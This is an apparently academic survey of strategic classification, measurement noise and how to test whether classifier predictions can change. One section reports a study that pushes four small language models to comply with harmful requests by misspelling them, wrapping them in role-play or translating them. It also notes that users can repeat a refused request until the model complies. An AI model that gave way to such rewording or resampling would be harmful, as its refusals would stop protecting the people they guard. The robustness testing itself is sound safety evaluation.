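People who know the rule may still not find the best change. In *The Double-Edged Sword of Behavioral Responses in Strategic Classification*, Ebrahimi, Vaccaro and Naghizadeh (2024) asked 100 online participants to advise a relative on how to divide 10 hours between the parts of a college application, a task with a known best answer. A bar chart showed how much each part counted. The first four hours on a part raised its score by 5 points each, the next four by 2.5 each, and any further hours by 1 each. Some participants saw two parts (a CV and a cover letter), and others saw four (with an interview and a LinkedIn profile).

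| Application | Participants | Found the best division | Missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two parts, similar weights | 27 | 21 | 6 |
| Four parts, similar weights | 25 | 14 | 11 |
| Two parts, unequal weights | 24 | 5 | 19 |
| Four parts, unequal weights | 24 | 1 | 23 |

With unequal weights, 42 of 48 people did not divide their hours in the best way, compared with 17 of 52 when the weights were similar. Most of them spread their hours too evenly. On average they gave the most important part 2.1 hours too few when there were two parts, and 4.1 too few when there were four. In the four-part version, 18 of 24 people spent time on the LinkedIn profile, which was never worth it. A few made the opposite mistake and put all 10 hours into the most important part. When the weights were similar, those who went wrong tended to favour the CV, which started with the lowest score.

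Ebrahimi and colleagues explain the even spreading as a misperception of the weights. They use a formula that psychologists developed for probabilities, in which a weight $z$ feels like

$$p(z) = \exp\!\big(-(-\ln z)^{\gamma}\big)$$

A value of $\gamma = 1$ means accurate perception, and smaller values mean more distortion. Suppose the CV has a weight of 0.75 and the letter 0.25. After four hours on the CV, another hour on it adds 2.5 × 0.75 = 1.9 points to the total, while a first hour on the letter adds 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. The best plan is eight hours on the CV and two on the letter. With $\gamma = 0.6$, she perceives the CV's weight as 0.62 and the letter's as 0.38. The extra hour on the CV now seems to be worth 1.6 points and the first hour on the letter 1.9, so she switches to the letter too early and spends six hours on the CV and four on the letter.

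That is about the size of the average error in the two-part version, but it reduces her gain only slightly, from 25 points to 23.75. Counting how many people miss the optimum therefore makes their responses look worse than they are, at least when the rule rewards every point. If the rule has a cut-off, the missing 1.25 points could decide the outcome.

In the noisy-response model of Jagadeesan and colleagues, people are as likely to overestimate the cut-off as to underestimate it. But if most people underrate the most important feature, their errors don't cancel out, and a decision-maker can't treat them as random noise around the best response. Ebrahimi and colleagues prove that people's mistakes can hurt the decision-maker as well as help it, because some of those who fall short of the cut-off are qualified. The study is small, with about 25 people per version, and each participant did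 the task once, for a relative who wasn't really applying.

### A model with psychological biases

Lv, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Rational Illusion*, cite the study by Ebrahimi and colleagues as evidence against best response and propose a replacement based on prospect theory, a psychological account of how people decide under risk. A person in their model feels losses more strongly than gains, distorts probabilities, and judges outcomes against a rough idea of how close she already is to approval. She picks the change $x'$ with the highest value of

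$$U(x,x') = w(p')\,(1-r)^{\alpha} \;-\; \kappa\, w(1-p')\, r^{\beta} \;-\; \kappa \lambda\, c(x,x')^{\beta}$$

Here $p'$ is the chance of approval she expects after the change, and $w$ distorts it by raising small probabilities and lowering large ones. Her reference point $r$ is her present chance of approval on a coarse scale, such as fifths. The first term is the pleasure of approval, which is greater if she thought approval unlikely, and the second is the pain of rejection, which is greater if she thought approval likely. The third treats the cost of the change as another loss. The exponents $\alpha$ and $\beta$ make the effect of an amount grow less than proportionally with its size, $\lambda$ scales the cost, and $\kappa$, set to 2.25, is the extra weight on losses.

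Suppose an applicant has a 40% chance of approval and could raise it to 70% at a cost of 0.1, where approval is worth 1. On expected value, she gains 0.3 at a cost of 0.1 and should make the change. With the paper's default settings and $\lambda = 1$, the change improves the first two terms by a total of 0.36, but the cost term is 2.25 × 0.1<sup>0.7</sup> = 0.45, so she does nothing. A bank that raised its cut-off because it wrongly expected her to act could turn away qualified people. Lv and colleagues call this over-defence. Under-defence is when people change more than the bank expected.

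They tested the model on six data sets, one of them synthetic. When the simulated people had biases, a classifier trained to expect such biases was 9 to 13 percentage points more accurate than one trained to expect rational responses. On a data set of US incomes, for example, the accuracies were 81.5% and 72.4%. When the simulated people were rational, the classifier trained to expect biases was less accurate on that data set, at 75.3% against 78.5%.

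All of these choices were simulated, and the simulated people had the same kind of biases that the best-performing classifier was designed for. The comparison therefore shows how much a wrong assumption about behaviour can worsen a classifier's performance, but not which assumption is right. Lv and colleagues describe how to estimate the biases from records of people's features before and after a change. The Kenyan experiment collected such records, and fitting the model to them would be a much better test.

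### Language models as respondents

Experiments with people are slow and expensive, so researchers might instead ask a language model what people would do. Xie, Rauch and Zhang (2025), in *How Strategic Agents Respond*, did something similar with three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. They simulated 1,000 people in each of five settings, including hiring, loans and law school admissions. The language model received a person's profile and a description of the task, but not the scoring rule, and advised the person how much effort to put into each feature. The researchers assumed that everyone followed the advice exactly, and compared the results with a theoretical best response.

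In most settings, the language models' advice raised the average score by about as much as the theory predicted, and in two settings GPT-5's advice raised it by more. A larger increase isn't necessarily a better response, because the person in the theory also weighs the effort required and stops when the gain no longer justifies more of it. The advice matched the theory less closely for individuals. It spread effort more evenly over the features and varied more from person to person than the theory predicted, and the match was worse when there were more features.

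Xie and colleagues conclude that the theory is a reasonable proxy, at least on average, for people who follow a language model's advice. That conclusion doesn't extend to people in general, because the study has no human responses to compare with and leaves that comparison for later work. The theory and the language model can agree on what a sensible applicant should do and still be wrong about what applicants actually do.

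The human evidence gives some reason to doubt the simulations. The Kenyan participants who hadn't seen the formula changed their behaviour in the wrong direction more often than not, whereas the simulated people improved their scores without seeing the rule. The tasks are very different, so this is only a hint. Participants in the college study spread their effort too evenly, much as the language models did, but only the participants could see the weights, so the pattern may have different causes in the two groups.

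### Writers who adapt to AI-text detectors

Language models also create new reasons to change inputs. Schools and conferences use detectors to flag text that a language model wrote, and writers can respond by editing the text or by delegating more or less of the writing. Jagadeesan, Hashimoto and Kleinberg (2026) model both decisions together in *LLM Detection as an Intervention*. In their model, the detector measures one attribute, such as how often typical AI words appear, while the text's quality also depends on other attributes. They prove that a detector can lead some writers to use a language model more.

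An invented example shows how. A writer can let a language model write none, half or all of a report. Delegating half saves her effort and improves the content, which is worth 7 to her, and delegating all of it is worth 10. But the model's stock phrases lower the quality by 4 if she delegates half and by 8 if she delegates everything. Removing them would take effort equivalent to 6 or 8.5, respectively. Without a detector, she leaves the phrases in and delegates half, for a net benefit of 3 instead of 2. Suppose a detector then imposes a penalty of 10 on any text with stock phrases. She has to remove them if she delegates anything, so half is worth 7 − 6 = 1 and all of it is worth 10 − 8.5 = 1.5. She now delegates everything, because going from half to all adds 3 in benefit and only 2.5 in cleanup effort.

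The evidence for this effect is theoretical. So is the evidence for the paper's second result, that a detector can lower the quality of what people write even when it penalises a bad attribute. The paper's data concern a third prediction, that the detected attribute rises when language models become available and falls once people start to look for it. Word frequencies in the abstracts of scientific preprints follow this pattern. But they don't measure how much any author used a language model, and the fall could also have come from newer models that use those words less.

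### Scores that bunch at a cut-off

Manipulation outside experiments can show up in administrative records as scores that pile up just past a cut-off. In *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (2011), Camacho and Conover found that scores on Colombia's poverty index bunched on the eligible side of the threshold. The bunching appeared around the time local officials received the scoring formula.

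Researchers can use the size and shape of the pile-up to learn about the cost of changing an input. In the earlier bank example, everybody between 8 and 10 points moves to the cut-off at 10. If there are normally 100 people at each point of the scale, 200 people move. From the empty stretch between 8 and 10, a researcher can infer that people will move up to 2 points to be approved, so the cost per point is half the value of approval.

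The number of extra people at the cut-off is not enough to test a model's assumptions, because different behavior can produce the same number. Suppose there are only 100. Perhaps approval is worth raising a score by 1 point at most, so only people within 1 point of the cut-off move. Or it is worth raising a score by up to 2 points, but only half the applicants know how. The researcher would find no scores within 1 point below the cut-off in the first case, and half the usual number within 2 points below it in the second. Real data are seldom this clear. Smooth scores don't prove that nobody is gaming, since people may misjudge the cut-off. The researcher also has to estimate what the scores would have looked like without any manipulation.

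Bunching at a cutoff doesn't show who changed the scores or how. In Colombia, the timing suggests that officials changed scores as well as households, and an interaction model that covered only what households can do would miss the officials' changes. Bunching could also come from honest effort, as when students study just enough to pass.

### Costs, differences and frequency

The costs of changing inputs are easiest to establish when a researcher varies the reward at random, and the researcher may not need to follow people for months. Björkegren and colleagues repeated their estimates using a single, randomly chosen week of payments for each person. Averaged over many repetitions, the costs had a correlation of 0.9987 with the original ones. A lender that sees each applicant once could therefore estimate average costs if it is willing to vary its rule at random. The estimates would hold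 for similar stakes, but the app paid at most about $10 a week, and people may do things for a large loan that they would not do for $10.

Asking people to guess is cheaper but much less informative. Björkegren and colleagues asked 171 people, including 13 experts, how Kenyans would respond to the payments. The guesses had a correlation of 0.30 with the measured costs of changing each behaviour. Respondents correctly guessed that sending texts would be among the easiest behaviours to change, but they greatly underestimated how widely the costs varied. One expected people to ring a friend and leave the line open all day if the app paid by the second, but average call length barely changed in the experiment.

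Measuring differences between people requires observing each person repeatedly. In the single-week exercise, the estimated effect of technical skill varied too much between repetitions to be useful. The college study has the same limitation because it collected only one answer per person, so it can't distinguish someone who always misjudges weights from someone who did so once.

The hardest thing to learn is how often people game a classifier without being invited to. The Kenyan participants got a weekly message saying that money was available. Outside the experiment, people in Kenya and Tanzania named getting larger digital loans among their top five reasons for saving in mobile accounts, according to a survey that Björkegren and colleagues cite. This isn't necessarily gaming, since saving may well make them better borrowers. Björkegren and colleagues also cite a press report about a fraudster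 who spent several months studying one lender's approvals with 30 SIM cards, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared. We can infer very little about him from an average cost estimated from 1,557 ordinary phone users.

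## How is noise specified?

Noise is change that nobody chose. A glucose analyser reads slightly high, or a clerk types a result in the wrong units, and the classifier receives a different input although the patient has done nothing. As in the earlier example of the misrecorded age, the only action is the null action:

$$A(x) = \{0\}, \qquad x' = x + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon \sim P_{x,0}$$

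The tester therefore only has to specify the probability distribution of $\varepsilon$. Responsiveness is then the probability that noise alone produces the target output. To measure how stable a prediction is, the tester can set the target to any output other than the current one.

### Sources of noise

| Source | Example | Downstream effect |
|---|---|---|
| Instrument error | One blood sample reads 6.8 and then 6.9 | Small, usually centred near zero |
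| Variation within a person | A patient's glucose is higher on Tuesday than on Monday | Small to moderate, around her usual level |
| Recording mistake | A clerk enters a result in the wrong units | Rare and large |
| Missing value | Software fills a gap with the average | The average minus the true value |
| Randomness in the classifier | A language model gives two answers to one prompt | None in the features |

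Software usually replaces a missing value with a plausible one, but this can introduce a large error. If a patient's glucose is 6.8 and the software fills in an average of 5.5, the input changes by −1.3, far more than most instrument errors would change it. Gaps in yes-or-no features are harder to notice. Gough, Marshall and Sitch (2025), in *Within-individual variation of HbA1c measurements in primary care*, assumed that patients had a disease only if their records contained a code for it. This common assumption turns every forgotten entry into a "no". Doctors also order more tests for patients they are worried about, so the probability of a missing value should depend on $x$.

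Randomness in the classifier doesn't quite fit the formula, because the features stay the same. A tester can fix this by adding the random seed to the input as a feature that changes on every run.

### Choosing the distribution

Laboratories usually state the size of noise as a coefficient of variation (CV), which is the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean. A CV of 5% means a standard deviation of 0.25 at a value of 5 and 0.5 at a value of 10. Because the noise grows with the true value, a tester who uses the same standard deviation for every patient will usually understate the noise for patients with high results.

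The CV also depends on the units. Laboratories report HbA1c, the marker of average blood sugar, in either mmol/mol or per cent, and the conversion adds a constant (per cent = 0.0915 × mmol/mol + 2.15). Gough and colleagues found a CV of 9.1% in mmol/mol for people without diabetes, which is about 5.6% after conversion. A tester who copies a CV from a paper that used the other unit will therefore get the noise wrong by more than a third.

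The shape of the distribution matters most when the noise is large. For the hormone aldosterone, *Estimation of inter-laboratory reference change values from external quality assessment data* gives a CV of 36.6% within a person and 18.6% between laboratories, or about 41% together. A normal distribution of that width would produce an impossible negative level about 0.7% of the time. If the errors multiply the true value instead of adding to it, results stay positive and the range becomes lopsided. With noise alone, 95% of second aldosterone results would then fall between 67% below and 203% above the first.

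A distribution can also be biased, meaning that its average isn't zero, and the feature's values may have limits. In one version of their liver-transplant test, Cheon and colleagues represent natural variation by lowering each patient's sodium by 2 to 5 units, but never below 125. A patient who starts at 126 therefore ends at 125 in every draw, so her sodium shifts by a fixed amount instead of varying.

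Errors in different features are often correlated. Zhai, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Effect of water intake on routine laboratory test parameters in healthy adults*, took blood from 33 students before and one hour after they drank half a litre of water. Creatinine fell by 2.8% on average, total cholesterol by 2.2% and HDL cholesterol by 1.9%. A tester who draws an independent error for each feature will miss that these shifts occur together. The ratio of total to HDL cholesterol, which some risk scores use, hardly changes, because both fall by nearly the same percentage.

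### A glucose result near the cut-off

Suppose a classifier flags anybody whose fasting glucose is 7.0 mmol/L or more, a common cut-off for diabetes. Zhai and colleagues quote a within-person CV of 4.7% from a European database of such figures and measured an analytical CV of 2.0% on their own instrument. If the two kinds of variation are independent, their squares add:

$$\text{CV} = \sqrt{4.7^2 + 2.0^2} \approx 5.1\%$$

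For a patient whose usual level is 6.8, this is a standard deviation of about 0.35. A reading crosses the cut-off if its error is at least 0.2, or 0.57 standard deviations, which happens with a probability of 28%.

A tester seldom knows the usual level, however. She has one reading of 6.8, which already contains an error, and the second reading will contain another. The difference between them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2} \times 0.35 \approx 0.49$, which raises the probability to 34%. Laboratories use the same $\sqrt{2}$ in the reference change value (RCV), the difference between two results above which they stop putting it down to noise:

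$$\text{RCV} = \sqrt{2} \times Z \times \sqrt{\text{CV}_A^2 + \text{CV}_I^2}$$

Here $\text{CV}_A$ is the analytical variation, $\text{CV}_I$ is the within-person variation, and $Z$ depends on the false-alarm rate the laboratory accepts. *Moving percentage of failed delta checks* calculates 19% for creatinine, using CVs of 2.5% and 4.7% and a $Z$ of 2.58 (one false alarm in a hundred). A rise in measured creatinine from 100 to 115 may therefore reflect no change in the patient.

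The 34% is still too high for most people with a reading of 6.8, because it treats every usual level as equally likely. Suppose usual levels in the screened population average 5.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Among people with a reading of 6.8, many more then have a usual level of 6.4 and happened to read high than have a usual level of 7.2 and happened to read low. The best guess for this patient's usual level is about 6.4, and her second reading has only an 8% chance of reaching 7.0. This effect, regression to the mean, probably explains part of the drop that Sampson and colleagues saw when they repeated raised glucose tests.

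The strength of the effect depends on the ratio of within-person to between-person variation, which is 0.7 in this example. At a ratio of 1, one person's results vary as much as the usual levels of different people, so a single reading is weak evidence about any one person. In *Learning Normal Representations for Blood Biomarkers* (2026), the ratio ranged from about 0.2 to 0.6 for three measures of red blood cells and from about 0.7 to 1.2 for glucose, sodium, potassium and calcium. The patients came from three cohorts, one of them in intensive care.

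Now add a second blood value, scaled so that it has the same usual level (6.8) and the same noise (0.35). The variance of the combined error is

$$\text{Var}(\varepsilon_1 \pm \varepsilon_2) = \sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 \pm 2\rho\,\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the errors. The table gives the probability that one pair of readings triggers the flag.

| Rule | Independent errors | Correlation of 0.5 |
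|---|---|---|
| Flag if the two values add up to at least 14.0 | 21% | 25% |
| Flag if both values are at least 7.0 | 8% | 14% |
| Flag if the first exceeds the second by at least 0.4 | 21% | 13% |

Correlated errors make the sum less stable, because a shared error doubles, and the difference more stable, because the shared error cancels. The middle row matters for any rule that requires two abnormal results as a safeguard. Requiring a second abnormal result cuts false flags from 28% to 8% when errors are independent, but only to 14% when they are correlated.

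### Where the numbers come from

The most direct way to estimate noise is to repeat measurements. Zhai and colleagues took five blood samples from each of 38 students at half-hour intervals and measured every sample twice. Differences between the two measurements of one sample come only from the instrument, and any further variation between samples comes from the student. The estimate depends heavily on the interval between samples. Urea varied by 2.3% within a morning, whereas the European database, which mostly covers day-to-day variation, gives 13.1%. For triglycerides, the figures are 5.5% and 19.8%. A tester checking whether a prediction would stay the same if the blood test were repeated next week needs the day-to-day figure.

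When a laboratory validates a new instrument, it measures only the analytical part of the noise. *Evaluation of the Biolabo Turbidimetric Assay for Automated Determination of Haemoglobin A1c* measured control samples at three concentrations, five times a day on five days, to separate within-day from between-day variation. A tester may not need a new experiment, since laboratories routinely run control samples. *Analytical Imprecision and Reference Change Values for Longitudinal Monitoring* derives its noise figures from these routine checks at several primary care sites.

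A noise estimate from one laboratory is too small for a classifier that several hospitals will use. For HbA1c, the inter-laboratory study found a CV of 5.1% between about 800 participants in a quality scheme, three times the 1.7% within a person. A laboratory that reads 5% high does so for all its patients, so repeating the test there won't reveal the error, but a patient who changes hospitals may get a different prediction. The tester should therefore draw the between-laboratory error once per laboratory, not once per reading.

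Published figures for within-person variation mostly come from small groups tested in careful conditions. Gough and colleagues used the records of 587,023 patients of British general practices, each with at least four HbA1c results. For people without diabetes, the CV was 9.1%, more than five times the published figure. The records cover a median of five years, in which people gained weight, fell ill and started treatment, so 9.1% is too high an estimate of how much a repeat test would vary a month later. The published figure is probably too low.

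The gap is clearest near the diabetes cut-off of 48 mmol/mol. Among patients whose first result was between 48 and 53, 26% had a second result at least 5.5 lower, which put them below the cut-off. Gough and colleagues attribute this to chance, which seems too strong. Even if each test went to a different laboratory, CVs of 1.7% and 5.1% would produce a fall of that size from a starting point of 50 only about 7% of the time. Much of the rest is probably real change, because people may change their diet or start medication after a worrying result. A tester who counted that change as noise and also modelled routine changes separately would count it twice.

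Specifying recording mistakes requires an audit of the records. Gough and colleagues noticed a cluster of HbA1c values around 7.7 mmol/mol, far below anything plausible, and concluded that most were percentages recorded with the wrong unit. A result of 7.7% equals about 61 mmol/mol, well into the diabetes range, so a classifier that reads it as 7.7 mmol/mol will treat a person with diabetes as unusually healthy. A tester can represent the mistake as a small probability that the percentage replaces the correct value. This error is easy to find because the two scales barely overlap. If a clerk swaps two patients' results, both values look plausible, and only a comparison with the laboratory's reports will reveal the swap.

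### Two heart recordings, four minutes apart

The studies above measured noise without a classifier. Hamada, Amemiya and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Variability and Influence of Measurement Conditions of AI‐Based Atrial Fibrillation Risk*, measured its effect on the predictions of a commercial product. The product takes a ten-second electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, while the heartbeat is normal. It estimates the chance that the patient has episodes of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, and reports one of four risk levels.

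Hamada and colleagues compared two recordings from each of 149 patients, made within four minutes of each other. The risk level stayed the same for 73 patients (49%), changed by one level for 69 and changed by two levels for 7. When they reran the classifier on 60 stored recordings, every result was the same, so the changes came from the recordings and not from randomness in the classifier. They tolerate a change of one level, which makes the classifier reproducible for 95% of patients. Whether that is reasonable depends on what a doctor does differently at each level.

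They also tried to find out which kind of noise was responsible. In a smaller group of 30 people, they moved the chest electrodes up or down by one rib space, a mistake that even experienced staff make. The risk level changed by at least two levels for 5 people with the electrodes too high and for 7 with the electrodes too low. But it also changed that much for 4 people when the researchers repeated the standard recording about 15 minutes later. Hamada and colleagues conclude that electrode placement matters. It may, but differences of one and three people in a group of 30 could easily be due to chance. Standard ECG measurements also did not explain whose risk level changed. A tester would struggle to write a formula for this noise and would do better to sample from pairs of real recordings.

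Other medical classifiers are more consistent. In *Repeatability of AI-based, automatic measurement of vertebral and cardiovascular imaging biomarkers*, 81.2% of people stayed in the same coronary calcium category on a second CT scan, and almost all the others moved to a neighbouring one. *Generalizable cancer detection from ultra-low-pass WGS via deep contextual modeling* describes a blood-based cancer classifier that labelled every cancer-free sample correctly, regardless of collection tube, sequencing machine or time in the freezer.

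Safdari, Keshav and colleagues (2025), in *The external validity of machine learning-based prediction scores from hematological parameters*, added published within-person variation to the blood counts that a COVID-19 classifier used. On Brazilian data, the AUC was 0.838 with the added noise and 0.841 in the comparison. *Everything is Varied* (2022), which introduced this kind of test, had found a clear loss of performance. The newer result is weaker evidence of stability than it looks, because the comparison data already contained a smaller amount of noise. A summary measure like the AUC can also make a classifier look steadier than it is, because it doesn't show how many patients got a different prediction.

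### Synthetic noise and real noise

Image researchers have long generated noise instead of measuring it. The 2019 benchmark Common Corruptions applies 15 artificial changes, such as blur, fog and snow, to ordinary photographs, each at five strengths. Such tests are easy to run, but they are useful only if a model that stays accurate in artificial fog also stays accurate in real fog.

Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) checked this in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* They compared how well models that label every pixel of a street scene perform on artificially altered photographs and on real ones taken in bad weather or darkness. They correlated the two sets of results across models, so a value of 1 would mean that the artificial test perfectly predicts how the models differ on the real photographs.

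| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 together | All conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Agnihotri and colleagues conclude from the top row that artificial noise can reliably stand in for real conditions when comparing models, but the other rows give reason for caution. Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog much better than artificial fog did, so an artificial change can share a name with a real condition without resembling it in the ways that affect a model's performance. The average may also predict well simply because some models are better at everything. A correlation also only measures how models compare, so it would still be perfect if every model failed twice as often in real fog as in artificial fog. A tester who needs a failure rate, such as the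 share of patients whose prediction flips, has to check the size of the artificial noise against real repeats.

### Changes to text

Spelling mistakes and differences in wording are a similar kind of noise for language models, but they can change the correct output. When an analyser misreads a patient's glucose, her health doesn't change, so the correct output doesn't either. A change to a text, however, may change its meaning, since a misspelling can turn one word into another and a translation can lose a qualification. If the correct output changes as a result, a different answer is no longer a sign of instability.

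Cheon and colleagues tested four small open-weight language models on a safety benchmark of 440 harmful requests that a safe model should refuse. They altered the requests in four ways and sampled several answers to each to capture the models' own randomness. A fifth model judged whether each answer complied. The table shows the share of answers that complied, so lower is better.

| Model | Original | Misspelled | Role-play | Chinese | French |
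|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 22.7% | 54.4% | 12.7% | 54.4% | 55.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.7% | 25.8% | 27.1% | 29.6% | 29.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.8% | 48.0% | 36.1% | 35.2% | 41.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 42.4% | 62.5% | 48.7% | 61.4% | 48.5% |

OLMo looks safest on the original requests, but its compliance rises by about 32 percentage points when the requests are misspelled, while Llama's falls slightly. A company choosing between the two on the original benchmark would pick OLMo, which is about twice as likely as Llama to comply with misspelled requests.

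Only some of these alterations resemble noise. Role-play is deliberate, so it belongs with strategic manipulation, and it is the alteration most likely to change what the request means. Translation is also a choice, but often an innocent one. A French speaker who writes in French isn't trying to get around anything, though an English speaker who has a refused request translated probably is. Misspelling is closest to noise, although the benchmark adds mistakes systematically and ordinary typing may contain far fewer. To estimate the effect of ordinary typing, a tester would need the rate and kinds of mistakes in real users' messages.

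The judge is another possible source of error. The same model judged every answer and was set to give the same verdict whenever it was shown the same answer, so it added no randomness. But if it misreads Chinese answers more often than English ones, part of the difference between those columns comes from the judge. People who read both languages could check a sample of its verdicts.

All four models date from 2024, and their compliance rates are a poor guide to newer and larger systems. The change in ranking is the more lasting result because it shows that a benchmark with one fixed wording can rank the wrong model higher.

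Even the randomness in a model's answers stops being noise when someone exploits it. A user can repeat a refused request until the model complies, so a test of single attempts will understate how often users succeed, as it would with repeated loan applications.

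## How is a classifier tested once the interaction model is fixed?

A tester can run the classifier on every reachable input or on a random sample of them. Testing every input can prove that no allowed change alters a prediction, but it is possible only when the features take a limited number of discrete values. Sampling works for any features, but it supports only a statistical claim, such as "fewer than 10% of the allowed changes succeed, with 95% confidence".

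### Listing every reachable input

Kothari and colleagues build the list with an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some unknowns must be whole numbers. The program finds the smallest nonzero change that the action set allows. The tester adds this change to the list, forbids it with an extra constraint and runs the program again. The list is complete when no solution remains. For somebody at (0, 0) in the small loan example, who has never applied before and is under 60, the program finds (1, 0) and (0, 1), then (1, 1), after which there are no more solutions.

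The number of reachable inputs multiplies with every feature that can change, so Kothari and colleagues split the features into groups that change independently and list the reachable values of each group separately. For example, a young applicant in the German credit data who starts at the lowest level of every scale has 16 combinations of years at her address and years of employment (her age follows from these), three possible states for her checking account, three for her savings account, and two for each of three yes-or-no features. This gives 16 × 3 × 3 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 1,152 reachable inputs, but the tester only has to find 16 + 3 + 3 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 28 entries across the groups and can then combine them.

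If the classifier approves any input on a list that stops early, the applicant can change her denial. If it approves none, the tester doesn't yet know whether she can. Kothari and colleagues suggest making a short list for everybody and completing it only for people whose short list contains no approval. The share of approvals on a short list doesn't estimate responsiveness, because the program finds the smallest changes first.

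They also prove a shortcut that requires no new queries. If an applicant can reach the inputs of a larger share of the people who repaid than the classifier wrongly denies, the classifier must approve at least one input within her reach, because it has too few wrong denials to cover them all. In the loan example, 90 people repaid. An applicant at (1, 0) can reach the inputs of 40 of them (44%), so any classifier that wrongly denies less than 44% of repayers leaves her a way to be approved. An applicant at (1, 1) can reach the inputs of only 15 (17%). The most accurate rule wrongly denies exactly those 15, so the shortcut doesn't guarantee that she can reach an approval, and her prediction is in fact fixed.

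Listing every reachable input soon becomes impractical. In the Twitter data, an account that starts from zero can reach more than 700 billion combinations of tweets, retweets and replies. The ratio of followers to followed accounts varies continuously, so no list could cover it. Kothari and colleagues avoided this second problem by sorting continuous features into bands before they trained their classifiers. A proof obtained this way doesn't carry over to a classifier that receives the exact values.

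### Drawing a sample

Cheon and colleagues draw a sample of reachable inputs as follows.

1. Put each feature in a group of its own. Whenever a limit or a downstream effect involves features from several groups, merge those groups.
2. For each group, propose a random change within the bounds of its features.
3. Check with an integer program whether the proposal meets all the limits on the group. If it doesn't, reject it and propose another change for that group.
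4. Draw the downstream effects, and add the change and the effects to the starting values.
5. Repeat until there are $n$ inputs, submit them to the classifier and count how many receive the target output.

The integer program in step 3 only checks whether the limits allow the proposed change, so it has no objective to optimise. If all proposals are equally likely, rejecting the disallowed ones leaves every allowed action equally likely to be sampled.

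Sampling each group separately saves a great deal of work. Suppose an input has five one-hot categories, each made up of three yes-or-no features. A random proposal for one category is valid in 3 cases out of 8. If the tester proposed all five at once and rejected the whole input for any mistake, she would need about 135 proposals on average to get one valid input. If she samples each category separately and retries only that category when a proposal fails, she needs about 13 proposals, each covering just three features. For groups this simple, she can also list the valid combinations and pick one at random.

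Rejection works badly for equations between continuous features. If the interaction model requires a person's age to rise by exactly as much as her time at an address, and both are decimal numbers, two independent proposals will practically never match. The tester should propose only the time at the address and calculate the age as a downstream effect.

### One counterexample, a rate or a threshold

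Cheon and colleagues distinguish three tasks. The simplest is falsification, in which the tester looks for a single counterexample to disprove a claim such as "no operator can get this account past the detector". The developer can then rerun that input after each attempted repair. Random draws find counterexamples inefficiently because they cover the whole action set evenly instead of concentrating where the classifier is likely to fail.

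In estimation, the tester reports the share of draws that reach the target, with a confidence interval. Cheon and colleagues calculate that 402 draws are enough for an interval 10 percentage points wide and 1,574 for one 5 points wide, since halving the width takes about four times as many draws. With 201 successes in 402 draws, for example, the tester could report a responsiveness between about 45% and 55%.

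The third task is to test whether responsiveness is below a threshold $\tau$. The tester starts from the assumption that it is not, and gives up that assumption only if the sample would then be very unlikely. If $k$ of $n$ independent draws succeed, the exact upper bound $\bar\rho$ is the rate at which $k$ or fewer successes would have probability $\alpha$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i}\, \bar\rho^{\,i}\, (1-\bar\rho)^{n-i} = \alpha$$

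Here $\alpha$ is the accepted risk of a false claim, usually 0.05. The tester may call the prediction unresponsive if $\bar\rho < \tau$. With no successes in 29 draws, $\bar\rho$ is 9.8%. One success raises it to about 15%.

The smallest useful sample follows from the case in which no draw succeeds. If the true responsiveness were $\tau$, each draw would fail with probability $1-\tau$, and all $n$ would fail with probability $(1-\tau)^n$. This has to be smaller than $\alpha$:

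$$(1-\tau)^n < \alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n \ln(1-\tau) < \ln\alpha \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n > \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln(1-\tau)}$$

The inequality reverses in the last step because $\ln(1-\tau)$ is negative. For $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\tau = 0.1$, the right-hand side is 28.4, so the tester needs 29 draws. For $\tau = 0.01$, it is 298.1, so she needs 299. The same calculation with one or two successes gives the other rows of the table.

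| Successes in the sample | Draws needed for $\tau = 0.1$ | Draws needed for $\tau = 0.05$ | Draws needed for $\tau = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 59 | 299 |
| 1 | 46 | 93 | 473 |
| 2 | 61 | 124 | 628 |

The tester has to choose the number of draws in advance. Suppose she draws 29 inputs, gets one success, and decides to continue to 46, hoping not to get another. Each row of the table is valid on its own, but this procedure gives her two chances to claim that the rate is below 10%. If the true rate is 10%, she will wrongly make that claim 7.2% of the time instead of at most 5%.

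A prediction that counts as fixed under this test may still change after a few of the allowed actions, as in the New York study. Cheon and colleagues give the threshold as 10%, not 1%, in the current text of that study, so nearly one in ten allowed actions could change a prediction that counts as fixed.

The result also depends on which claim the test requires evidence for. In a test for preclusion, the tester flags a prediction only when she can show that responsiveness is low. A lender who drew only 20 inputs per applicant could therefore never flag anybody at a threshold of 10%, and could present the result as a clean audit. In the bot study, a prediction counts as gameable only if the test certifies a rate of at least 5%, so doubtful cases count as safe. A platform that wants assurance should instead require evidence that the rate is below 5%, which takes at least 59 draws per account.

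### How large a sample is large enough?

The minimum sample makes a finding possible but not likely. Suppose $\tau$ is 10% and the true responsiveness is 5%. The chance that all 29 draws fail is only 23%, so the tester will usually miss a prediction that is below the threshold. To plan a better test, she picks a true rate she wants to detect and increases $n$ until the chance of detecting it is high enough.

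Cheon and colleagues did this for the language models described earlier, testing whether each complied with fewer than 40% of altered harmful requests. They assumed that each model would comply with altered requests at the same rate as with the originals, and aimed for a 95% chance of detection. The test required 79 answers from OLMo, which complied with 22.7% of the originals, and 159 from Llama, which was closer to the threshold at 27.7%. For the other two models, which were closer still or above it, the calculated number was more than 2,000.

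The published rate for OLMo on misspelled requests, 54.4%, matches 43 compliant answers out of 79. That sample is large enough to show that the model exceeds the 40% limit, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 43% to 66%. The binomial formula requires the answers to be independent. Answers to 79 different requests are independent if the tester picks the requests at random, but ten answers to each of eight requests would not be, because some requests are easier to refuse than others.

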